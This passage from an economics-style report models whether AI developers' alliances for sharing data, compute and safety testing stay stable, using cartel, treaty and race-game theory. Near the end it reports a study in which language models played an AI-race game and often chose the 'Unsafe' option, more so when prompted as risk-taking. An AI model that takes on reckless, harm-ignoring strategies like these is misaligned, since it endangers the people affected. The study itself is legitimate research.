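The outcome also depends on who controls membership. In another version, any company can join the sharing agreement without the members' consent, so they can't shut out a small company. A company then always gains by joining a group that has more data than it does, so only the companies with the most data might stay out.

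Exclusion can also be stable. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) studied companies that compete for shares of a fixed market. If customers all choose the most accurate model, a stable exchange of data always exists, but it may leave companies out. With three identical companies, two can share all their data with each other and take half the market each, instead of a third each if all three share. The excluded company cannot break up the pair. It would have to help one member beat the other while matching that member's accuracy. The excluded company and that member would then have half the market each, so the member would gain nothing by switching.

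The pair becomes vulnerable if less accurate models also attract some customers. The excluded company can offer one member all its data in return for a little of that member's. That member would become the clear market leader, and the excluded company would get a few customers instead of none. Tang and colleagues prove that in this case a stable exchange may not exist. If market share is proportional to accuracy, and accuracy to the amount of data received, then by their formula some group of three companies or fewer can always raise every member's share by close to half when there are three companies in total. The figure approaches 21% as the number of companies grows.

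A stable exchange exists again if every coalition must divide its revenue equally among its members, because the lopsided offer no longer works. Like the fixed equal split in a hedonic game, this rule can stabilize a group that leaves somebody out.

### Alliances in a contest

Dollinger (2024), in *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests*, considers identical players who spend effort to win a fixed prize. An alliance's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and its members split the prize equally if they win. If all the players join one alliance, there is no contest, so they share the prize without spending any effort.

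With three players and a cost that rises in proportion to effort, the payoffs in ninths of the prize are:

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Each player when all are separate | 1 |
| A pair, in total | 2 |
| The player outside the pair | 4 |
| All three together, in total | 9 |

A player can free ride by leaving the three-way alliance. Each member gets 3 ninths, but a player who leaves gets 4 ninths if the other two stay together. The leaver gains because the remaining two put in less effort when they have to split the prize, so the leaver wins two thirds of the time.

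Dollinger proves that no set of alliances is stable if players expect the others to stay together after a member leaves. Members of any alliance want to leave it, but when all players are separate, they want to form one large alliance. If players instead expect an alliance to collapse when a member leaves, the alliance of all players is stable. Dollinger considers the first expectation more realistic, because neither side's alliance in the Second World War collapsed as soon as a member changed sides.

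Players can also form technological partnerships, which divide each member's cost of effort by the number of partners. A partnership of all players keeps the alliance together only if the partners can expel anyone who leaves the alliance.

Whether this threat works depends on how the cost of effort rises. Dollinger proves that the threat holds an alliance of any size together if the cost rises with the square of effort. If a player is expelled from an alliance of n players and continues alone, it wins with probability 1/n. This equals the share of the prize it would have received by staying, but it now also bears the cost of its effort.

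If costs rise in proportion to effort, an expelled player can expect a quarter of the prize, whatever the size of the alliance. Dollinger states that the threat of expulsion fails for three or more players. But the payoff formula implies that it works for three, since each gets a third of the prize by staying, and fails for five or more, since each then gets a fifth or less.

The partnership resembles a pool of compute that members lose if they leave a wider agreement. But Dollinger's stable alliance ends the contest, while AI developers that share compute or safety testing would usually keep competing for customers, and possibly for a large commercial prize.

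## How many developers would stay in a shared safety-testing programme?

In a standard model of environmental treaties, no more than three countries stay in an agreement, however many could join. Applied to the part of safety testing that benefits everyone, the same model predicts that no more than three developers would stay. The stable group can be larger if members get something outsiders can't, and smaller if joining brings burdens that outsiders avoid.

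### What members can keep and what everyone gets

A testing programme can reserve some benefits for members, such as the use of its test suites, machines and specialist staff, and a certificate that helps them win customers. A developer that leaves loses them, just as a mobile operator that leaves a network-sharing agreement loses the use of its partners' base stations.

Other benefits reach everyone. If the programme finds a dangerous flaw before a model's release, outsiders also escape the consequences of any accident it might have caused. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that one serious accident could damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also expects developers to do too little safety research, because they must pay large fixed costs up front and much of the benefit goes to others.

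Joint climate research has a similar mixture of benefits. *Overlapping Climate Clubs under Transaction Costs* models research alliances whose emissions cuts benefit the whole world but whose findings go only to the partners. Developers in a testing programme can partly choose this mixture. If they publish a test method, more people benefit, but other developers have one less reason to join.

### Stability in cartels

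The usual way to analyse the public part comes from research on cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) analyses a market of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and produce less to raise the price. Outsiders sell at the same high price without cutting their own output, so they always earn more than members.

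It may seem that every member should therefore leave, but a departure also lowers the price. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving alone, once the price has adjusted. It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining alone. If M(k) is a member's payoff when the group has k members, and O(k) is an outsider's, the two conditions are

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

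d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some cartel always meets both conditions when the number of firms is finite. Start with one firm and add others for as long as the next one would gain by joining. When the process stops, no outsider wants to join, and no member wants to leave because the last one gained by joining. In their numerical example, the only stable cartel has three members in any market with four or more firms. If firms were so small that one departure didn't affect the price, no cartel would be stable.

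*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied this kind of reasoning to treaties that no outside authority can enforce. A country that stays out of a treaty benefits from other countries' emission cuts, much as a firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price.

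### Why the group stops at three

Suppose that each unit of testing, whoever does it, is worth b to every developer because it makes accidents less likely. Doing q units costs a developer cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The developers are identical, and the model leaves out competition for customers.

An outsider considers only its own benefit. It adds effort until the next unit would cost it b, which happens at b/c units. The members of a group of k choose their efforts to maximize their joint payoff. Each unit is worth kb to the group, so each member supplies kb/c. With n developers in all, total effort is

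(b/c) × (k² + n − k).

Subtracting each developer's cost from its benefit gives the payoffs, in units of b²/c:

M(k) = k²/2 − k + n

O(k) = k² − k + n − ½

A member therefore gains this much by staying instead of leaving:

M(k) − O(k − 1) = −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

This is positive for a group of two, zero for three and negative for anything larger. The total number of developers, n, cancels out, so the limit on group size is the same whether there are six developers or sixty. Making testing cheaper doesn't raise the limit either, because b and c scale the result without changing its sign.

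With six developers, the figures are as follows. Effort is in units of b/c and payoffs are in units of b²/c.

| Members | Total effort | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | – |

All six developers would be better off in a programme of six than in one of three, but a fourth won't join the first three because its net benefit would fall from 11.5 to 10. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, split this decision into two steps. First, the newcomer raises its effort from 1 unit to 3, to match the existing members. Its benefit rises by 2 and its cost by 4, so it loses 2. Then all four raise their effort from 3 to 4. The newcomer's benefit rises by 4 and its cost by 3.5, so it gains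 0.5, which leaves it 1.5 worse off overall.

The second step is always worth half a unit, while the loss in the first grows quickly with the size of the group. For the third member, the gain equals the loss, so it is indifferent between joining and staying out. Karp and Simon assume that an indifferent country joins. If joining took any extra effort, even a few days of lawyers' time, the third developer would stay out and the programme would have two members.

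Other versions of the model give similar numbers. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and reports that stable groups typically have two or three members, and at most four when costs and benefits are both quadratic. Karp and Simon cite three laboratory studies that moderately supported the prediction of low participation.

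A group of three achieves a smaller share of the possible gain from cooperation when there are more developers in total. According to a formula from Karp and Simon, the group achieves all of the gain when there are only three developers, two thirds when there are four, 32% when there are six and about 3% when there are twenty. The model's prediction is therefore much less pessimistic if only a few developers train the AI systems that need testing.

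### Larger groups that ask for less

Many environmental treaties have far more than three members, so the prediction is wrong if taken literally. But the largest treaties tend to require the least of their members. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counted 186 parties to the UN climate convention, which set no specific emission limits, but only 38 countries that had originally accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The few studies that measured results suggested that countries cut emissions about as much as they would have without a treaty.

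In the six-developer example, a less ambitious programme can keep more members. Suppose members agree to make only half the effort that would be best for the group, which is 3 units each in a group of six and 2.5 each in a group of five. With all six inside, each gets a payoff of 13.5. A developer that left would get 13, so all six stay. Total effort is then 18 units and the six developers get 64% of the possible gain, compared with 12 units and 32% under the more demanding rule, which only three would accept.

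The limit of three also depends on how cost rises with effort. Karp and Simon analyse a case in which each country can do a fixed amount at a constant cost per unit. A testing programme would fit this case if each developer either ran one standard set of tests or didn't. Suppose one developer's tests cost 3.5 to run and are worth 1 to each of the six developers. Testing is then worthwhile for a group only if it has at least four members. If one of the four left, the other three would stop testing, because each developer's tests would cost 3.5 but be worth only 3 to the group, and the leaver would get nothing. All four therefore stay, and a fifth developer has no reason to join because the tests will happen without it.

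In this case, a higher cost produces a larger group:

| Cost of one developer's tests | Stable group | Total gain | Gain if all six tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All six developers take part only when testing is barely worth its cost. Similarly, Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, from fewer than three in one case to 200 in another.

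Karp and Simon show, however, that large groups can also form when the gains are large. This requires the cost of each extra unit of effort to rise much more slowly beyond a certain point. For all six developers to stay, it would have to rise only a sixteenth as fast as before once each developer was making 5 units. Each member of the full group would then make 21 units. If one left, the others would cut their effort to 5 units each, and the leaver would lose as much from those cuts as it saved by doing less itself. Automated testing might have costs like this, because running another test costs little once a developer has built the system, but nobody has measured whether the change is large enough.

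### What a departing member expects

Chander and Tulkens (2006) argue in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* that an agreement among all countries can be stable. They use the gamma-core, which assumes that if some members leave, the rest act separately. In the six-developer example, a developer that left alone would then get 5.5 instead of 18. Larger groups would also lose by leaving, and even five developers that left together would get only 13.5 each.

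Internal stability assumes the opposite, that the other five stay together. They reduce their effort from 6 units each to 5, and the leaver gets 25.5. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the resulting theses of "small stable coalitions" and a "grand stable coalition". Both approaches can start from the same costs and benefits, but they disagree because they differ in how the leaver expects the others to respond.

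Barrett has objected that the threat to split up is not credible. The five remaining developers each get 13.5 a year if they stay together and only 5.5 if they separate, so each would lose 8 a year by carrying out the threat. Chander and Tulkens rely on Chander's argument that the others will split up if this leads everyone to reunite. If all six reunited after a year, each of the five would get 18 a year instead of 13.5 and would recover its loss within two more years.

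The other members might reasonably tolerate the departure of a minor member, so they could threaten a large developer more convincingly than a small one. Developers would also find it awkward to explain to customers and governments that they had cut safety testing to discipline a rival.

Grabisch and colleagues describe an intermediate view, developed by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, in which a country considering leaving predicts who else will leave. Suppose one of the programme's five members considers leaving. It can foresee that another would follow, because a group of four is unstable. It would then get 11.5 as an outsider to a group of three, less than the 13.5 it gets by staying. A group of five is therefore stable, which makes a group of six unstable because a member can leave and rely on the other five to continue.

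This prediction changes if each member's payoff is even slightly lower, because the third member of a group of three would then rather leave. By the same reasoning, groups of two, four and six become stable, and groups of three and five become unstable. An analyst who knew the developers' payoffs almost exactly could therefore still predict the wrong number of members.

### Paying developers to join

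The first three members could try to pay a fourth to join. The fourth would need 1.5 to make up for what it loses by joining, and each of the three would gain 2.5 from its membership, so they could easily afford to pay 0.5 each. But each would then be left with 9.5, and could get 11.5 by leaving if the other three continued. To stop everyone from leaving, each of the four would need 11.5, or 46 in total, but together they get only 40.

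Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can enlarge a group, but only with some form of commitment. If the first three developers could bind themselves to stay, they could pay the other three to join. Each newcomer would need 25.5, the amount it could get by leaving a group of six. That would leave the first three with 10.5 each, still more than the 7.5 they get in a programme of three.

### How member-only benefits enlarge the group

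Now suppose the programme also gives each member a benefit that outsiders can't obtain, worth m in the same units. A group of k is internally stable if

m ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

A fourth member stays if m is at least 1.5, a fifth if it is at least 4 and a sixth if it is at least 7.5. Each developer in a group of six spends 18 on testing, so keeping all six requires member-only benefits worth about 42% of each member's testing costs. A group of four requires 19%.

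*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* describes a general remedy for free riding, in which negotiators tie a benefit that everyone receives to one they can withhold from outsiders. Carraro and Siniscalco proposed linking environmental agreements to joint research and development, and Barrett proposed linking them to trade. Developers could similarly reserve access to a shared pool of compute for members of a testing programme.

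m includes only the benefit that a developer can't get elsewhere. If an independent company sells equally good tests and certificates, membership is worth only the difference in price. A certificate's value may also change as the programme grows. If customers come to expect one, developers lose more by staying out. But if the certificate mainly distinguishes members from their rivals, it is worth less once everyone has it, and members may prefer to keep the last developers out.

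A charge for leaving has a similar effect on existing members. Grabisch and colleagues show in an example that such a charge can produce a larger stable group. In the six-developer case, a charge of 1.5 would keep a fourth member from leaving, but it would not attract one, because only developers that join and then leave pay it.

### How testing differs from cutting emissions

A developer that tests a model may find a dangerous ability, which could delay the release or alarm customers. A country doesn't run this risk when it cuts its emissions. Suppose the risk lowers a developer's payoff by b for each unit of testing it does, whether or not it belongs to the programme. The stable group still has three members, but every developer does one unit less testing. With six developers, total testing falls from 12 units to 6 when three cooperate, and from 6 to zero when none do.

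The effect on membership is greater if members must reveal their results while outsiders can keep theirs private, because disclosure then lowers only members' payoffs. Any such loss makes the third member leave, and a loss above 0.5 also breaks up the remaining pair. A programme with strict disclosure rules therefore needs member-only benefits to keep even two members.

Joint testing can also reveal how a developer builds and protects its models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint safety work can expose sensitive information, help a rival catch up, and give hostile partners a chance to hide weaknesses in shared software. They are concerned mainly with governments, and especially with tests for abilities related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but companies face commercial versions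 of the same risks. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols one of the more suitable areas for cooperation, but outsiders can use a published protocol too, so it gives developers little reason to join.

Effort is also harder to measure in testing than in emission control. A country's emissions can be estimated in tonnes, but two developers can run the same number of tests with very different chances of finding a problem. Finus distinguishes between countries that free ride by staying out of an agreement and those that join and then break its terms. In a programme of six, a member that secretly made 1 unit of effort instead of 6 would get 30.5, compared with 25.5 if it left openly, because the others would not know to reduce their own effort. A member of the stable group of three would also gain by cheating secretly, raising its payoff from 7.5 to 9.5.

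A developer that cheats secretly still receives member-only benefits, so those benefits don't prevent cheating. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler, 2021) proposes that countries pay into a fund when they join a climate treaty and later get money back in proportion to the emission cuts they have achieved. The paper shows that a well-designed fund can prevent both kinds of free riding. A testing programme could copy this scheme only if someone could verify how thoroughly each member had tested. If payments depended on the number of tests, developers could earn them by running many easy ones.

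Some evidence, though only from games, suggests that developers might behave this way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies. Company teams generally stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players risk much less than companies do.

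## Why might an AI developer defect where a network operator would stay?

A mobile operator that leaves a shared network has to replace the base stations it was using, and it will probably have much the same customers afterwards. An AI developer that leaves an alliance can use what it learned there to win customers from its former partners. It may also expect the competition to end soon with one large winner, which would leave the others little time to punish it for leaving. The danger that advanced AI poses to everyone gives a developer a reason to cooperate only if the developer believes its own restraint makes a disaster less likely.

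### What a partner gains by leaving

| | Operators sharing base stations | Developers sharing compute | Developers sharing safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Fixed in the models, fairly stable in practice | Contested | Contested |
| What a leaver keeps | Its licences and customers, but not its partner's masts | Its own chips, and copies of anything it trained in the pool | Test methods, and knowledge of its partners' models |
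| How easily partners notice cheating | Easily, because networks count traffic | Fairly easily inside the pool, but hardly at all outside it | With difficulty |
| How long the relationship lasts | Often ten years or more | Uncertain, because one developer may win | Uncertain, because one developer may win |
| Who bears the harm from cheating | Mainly the partner | Mainly the partners | Possibly everyone, including the cheater |

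The base-station models assume that each operator's customers are fixed, so an operator loses no business by helping a partner. But many of an AI developer's customers use models over the internet and can quickly try a competitor's. If a pool of compute helps developer B train a better model, developer A may lose business to B. A could prevent this by withdrawing its chips before B finishes training.

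Shared masts also make it hard for operators to leave. T-Mobile and O2 each ran half of their shared Czech network, so each would have had to build its own network in the other half before leaving. A developer that owns few machines depends on a compute pool in the same way, because it can't take the data centres with it. But it can copy a trained model, and engineers who have worked on a joint test remember how it works. A developer that leaves a testing programme loses only the future benefits, so the best time to leave is just after it has learned the most.

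Partners can check some contributions more easily than others. A data centre can record how many hours of chip time each member used, much as a network counts roaming customers. But the record doesn't cover chips that a member keeps outside the pool, and partners also can't easily check how thorough a member's safety testing is.

The harm from cheating is the only factor that gives developers a stronger reason than operators to behave well. A developer that skips a test may cause an accident that ruins its own business along with everyone else's, whereas an operator that understates its roaming traffic leaves its partner with the cost.

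### When the threat of ending cooperation is enough

The core assumes binding agreements. If nobody can enforce an agreement, members may still keep to it because they want the cooperation to continue. Suppose a partner can gain G once by cheating, after which the others stop cooperating and it loses L in every later period. Let d be the value today of one unit received next period. The later losses are worth

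L × (d + d² + d³ + …) = L × d/(1 − d),

so the partner resists the temptation if

G ≤ L × d/(1 − d).

With G = 5, L = 1 and d = 0.95, the later losses are worth 19, which is more than the gain of 5, so the partner does not cheat. Suppose there is a 20% chance after each period that the race ends, perhaps because one developer has won. The next period's payoff counts only if the race is still on, so d falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The later losses are then worth only about 3.2, and the partner cheats. In this example, cooperation fails once the chance of the race ending is above about 12% per period.

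Slow detection can have the same effect. Suppose the race never ends, but a developer that cheats gains 5 in every period until the others notice. With the same L and d, cooperation holds if they notice after three periods but fails if they notice after four.

Operators sharing a network are close to the favourable case. They expect to need coverage for decades, so d is high, and L includes the cost of rebuilding. A developer may have a larger G, because cheating also gives it a head start over its competitors. If it believes its next model will settle the competition, it is in effect in the last period, with no later losses to deter it from defecting.

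### How a prize encourages speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how strongly competition could tempt developers to go faster than they would under a common rule. In the model, three developers pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

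A developer that does more capability research gets through the period sooner but has less time for safety research, and safety research lowers the danger at every later stage. If any one developer causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything they have at stake. Otherwise, each keeps a business of fixed value, and one also wins a commercial prize.

A head start improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies the developer's odds against a rival by e^k, where k measures how sensitive the contest is to speed. If k is 0.075, a developer that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

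Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the amount by which H falls if all the developers take one month longer. Under a common rule, everyone waits together and nobody's odds change, so the only cost is that the payoff arrives later. If r is the monthly discount rate, another month of delay is worthwhile when

V ≥ r.

If one of N developers waits alone, the total hazard falls by only V/N, because the others carry on as before. The developer still pays r for the delay. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it k(N − 1)p/N, where p is the prize's share of everything at stake. It therefore waits only if

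V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N,

or, multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

Gan calls these two minimum values of V "hurdles". With three developers, r at 0.25% a month, k at 0.075 and p at one half, the hurdle under the common rule is 0.25% a month. For a developer in the race, it is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25%. A competing developer would accept an extra month only if it reduced the danger by 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

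The table shows the results.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring. But a common rule is unstable without enforcement, because a developer that speeds up alone gets the whole benefit of its better chance at the prize, while its two rivals bear most of the added risk.

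These figures depend on scenario assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose k so that the model would produce this result. The 8.3% therefore reflects how strong the incentives would have to be to produce such a race, and is not evidence that real developers face incentives that strong.

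The gap is smaller in a less dangerous scenario. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the hurdle in the race is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability of catastrophe from racing is below about 12%, no value of k produces the assumed race, because impatience and disregard for the others' losses would already push developers beyond 50%.

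The share of the added risk that comes from the prize also depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan first makes the prize independent of speed, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If each developer first takes full account of the hazard it creates, the prize explains only 39% of the difference. The two orders average 65% in the main scenario and 44% in the less dangerous one. Developers race at the assumed speed only when the prize depends on speed and they disregard the hazard to others.

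If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even developers bound by a common rule would not slow down.

### When shared danger makes restraint stable

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace and keeps to it, so developers cannot respond to one another during the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and the firms' maximum speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm advancing at full speed raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

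Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and g is one half. When both firms race, each one's profit grows by 10% a year. When both keep pace with safety, it grows by 5%. They lose 5 percentage points of growth by slowing together, but a firm that slows alone loses 10. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- **Below 5% a year**, or (1 − g)(α − β), joint restraint is unstable, because both firms would do better by racing.
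- **Between 5% and 10%**, racing and restraint are both stable. A firm slows down if it expects its rival to do the same.
- **Above 10%**, or (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and racing is not. A firm at the safety limit would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races.

High shared risk can therefore make restraint self-enforcing. Alliances matter most in the middle range, because there both firms prefer restraint but neither can bring it about alone. The range's width is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that one firm's progress does to the other. If customers were fixed and β were zero, the range would disappear, and firms that gained from slowing together would also gain from slowing alone.

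Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range a simple threat is enough to sustain restraint. Both firms keep pace with safety, and if either stops doing so, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races. In the testing programme described earlier, by contrast, members hurt themselves by breaking up a group to punish a leaver.

The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. If the firms in the example above discount future profits at 30% a year, then by Fudenberg and Koh's formula a 6% risk sustains restraint only if the delay is shorter than about ten and a half months. At 9%, restraint holds for delays of up to about six years. Above 10% it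 holds for any delay, and below 5% it fails even with immediate disclosure.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to race. Suppose developers A and B can each deploy a powerful system. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 10, and any deployment brings each developer an expected loss of 20. If A is sure that B will deploy, A has the same expected loss of 20 whatever it does, but deploying as well gives it an even chance at the prize, worth 5. A is therefore better off deploying, and would be even if the expected loss were 200.

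But if B is willing to wait, A would gain 10 and lose 20 by deploying, so A should wait too. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable for this reason, once the harm from AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Tan's own model, the race is already under way and each developer assumes its rival will accelerate. The models differ mainly on whether a developer can still prevent the disaster by holding back. An alliance could convince developers that they can, but only if its members can show one another that they are waiting.

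### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

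When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Tan's developers reason the same way.

Gan also finds that the hurdle for slowing down rises with the number of developers, from 5% a month with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each new developer in Gan's calculation brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms. In either model, a merger between two developers could therefore make the others more willing to slow down, but neither model covers whether the merged firm would stay together.

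The models differ on how much one firm's restraint would slow its competitors. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's remaining business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario sets the prize at exactly this threshold, so rivals don't react to small changes and only partly follow large ones.

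### How people and language models play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played against each other online in pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The table shows what a player earned in a round.

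| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, which gave an average of nine rounds. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100, and companies that tied split the prize. A winner then risked losing everything it had earned. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

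At the two higher maximums, if both players always played Safe for nine rounds, they would earn 59 each, more than the 27 (at the 60% maximum) or 7 (at the 90% maximum) they could expect if both always played Unsafe. But a player could win the race against a rival that always played Safe by playing Unsafe just once. Even at the 90% maximum, that move would carry only a 10% risk and raise the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

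Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later analyses, the rival's behaviour mattered more. When participants were level with their rival and had just played Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the rival had just played Unsafe. Participants also tended to play Unsafe more when they had fallen behind, though this result was weaker and depended on both players' choices in the previous round.

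These patterns fit the idea that one developer's defection leads to others. They need confirmation, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after seeing that their original predictions had failed. The experiment also does not test whether shared danger encourages restraint, because an Unsafe winner could lose its own earnings but could not harm its rival.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game. It compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from the people in the original experiment. The table shows how often each played Unsafe in the first five rounds.

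| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73–83% |

Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns. Although the averages were similar, people used all 11 patterns, while about 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into just three, all mostly Safe. People responded mainly to the rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players and two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk.

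In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's head as very willing to take risks, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). A developer that used such a model to predict its rivals could get opposite answers about whether the leader or the last-placed player is more likely to play Unsafe, depending on small changes in the description.

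Pham and colleagues also checked whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Its choices may therefore have reflected the wording of the prompt more than any strategy. They did not run this full check on the seven models in the table, so those models' results are weak evidence about strategic reasoning.

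### What follows for sharing compute

These models and experiments concern how fast developers go. None includes a compute pool or a joint testing programme, but they suggest how the temptation to defect would differ between the two.

A developer that relies on a rival's machines could lose them when it needs them most. In Gan's main scenario, halving a developer's research compute from the start lengthens its dangerous period from 18 months to about 22. If two rivals kept their original pace, the developer's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 27%. The rival that owns the machines gains from this, which gives it a reason to reclaim them that a base station's owner lacks. The members can see that the machines have been withdrawn, but that does not recover the lost months.

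A pool that is stable and profitable for its members could also make a race among many developers more dangerous. Pooling leaves each member with more resources, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources reduce the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below their critical number, because firms spend enough of them on safety, but increase the risk when it is above.

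Developers would have less reason to race if they shared their research findings as well as their machines. In Gan's ideal case, every developer immediately publishes each finding about capabilities. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research adds to the danger of one common set of models. The hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.25% a month, the same as under a common rule. Private research or delayed publication would bring back some of the race. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out.

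### What follows for sharing safety tests

Shared tests that everyone can run quickly give no developer a head start, so the prize is no reason to refuse them. Tests that delay a release can leave a developer behind if its rivals don't wait too. Leaving aside the reduction in danger, Gan's figures imply that a month's delay lowers a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75% if it waits alone, but only 0.25% if all three developers wait. A testing programme would therefore be easier to keep together if every member had to wait equally long. Each member would still gain by secretly skipping the wait, and a developer close to winning would gain the most.

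Better tests may also encourage developers to go faster. If sharing made safety research 25% more productive and nobody changed pace, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing developers respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the probability falls only to 66%. When safety research becomes even more productive, the faster race cancels about a quarter to a third of the improvement. The tests still make everyone safer, but an agreement on testing that leaves speed unrestricted, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not slow the race in this model.

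One advantage of testing over shared compute is that rivals learn sooner that a developer has pulled ahead if outside evaluators can examine models before release. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this makes restraint easier to sustain, because a developer can't gain as large a secret lead. The benefit is greatest when the danger is moderate, because developers race when the danger is low even if they can see all of each other's progress, and hold back without needing to see it when the danger is high enough.

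## Which alliances have AI developers formed, and on what terms?

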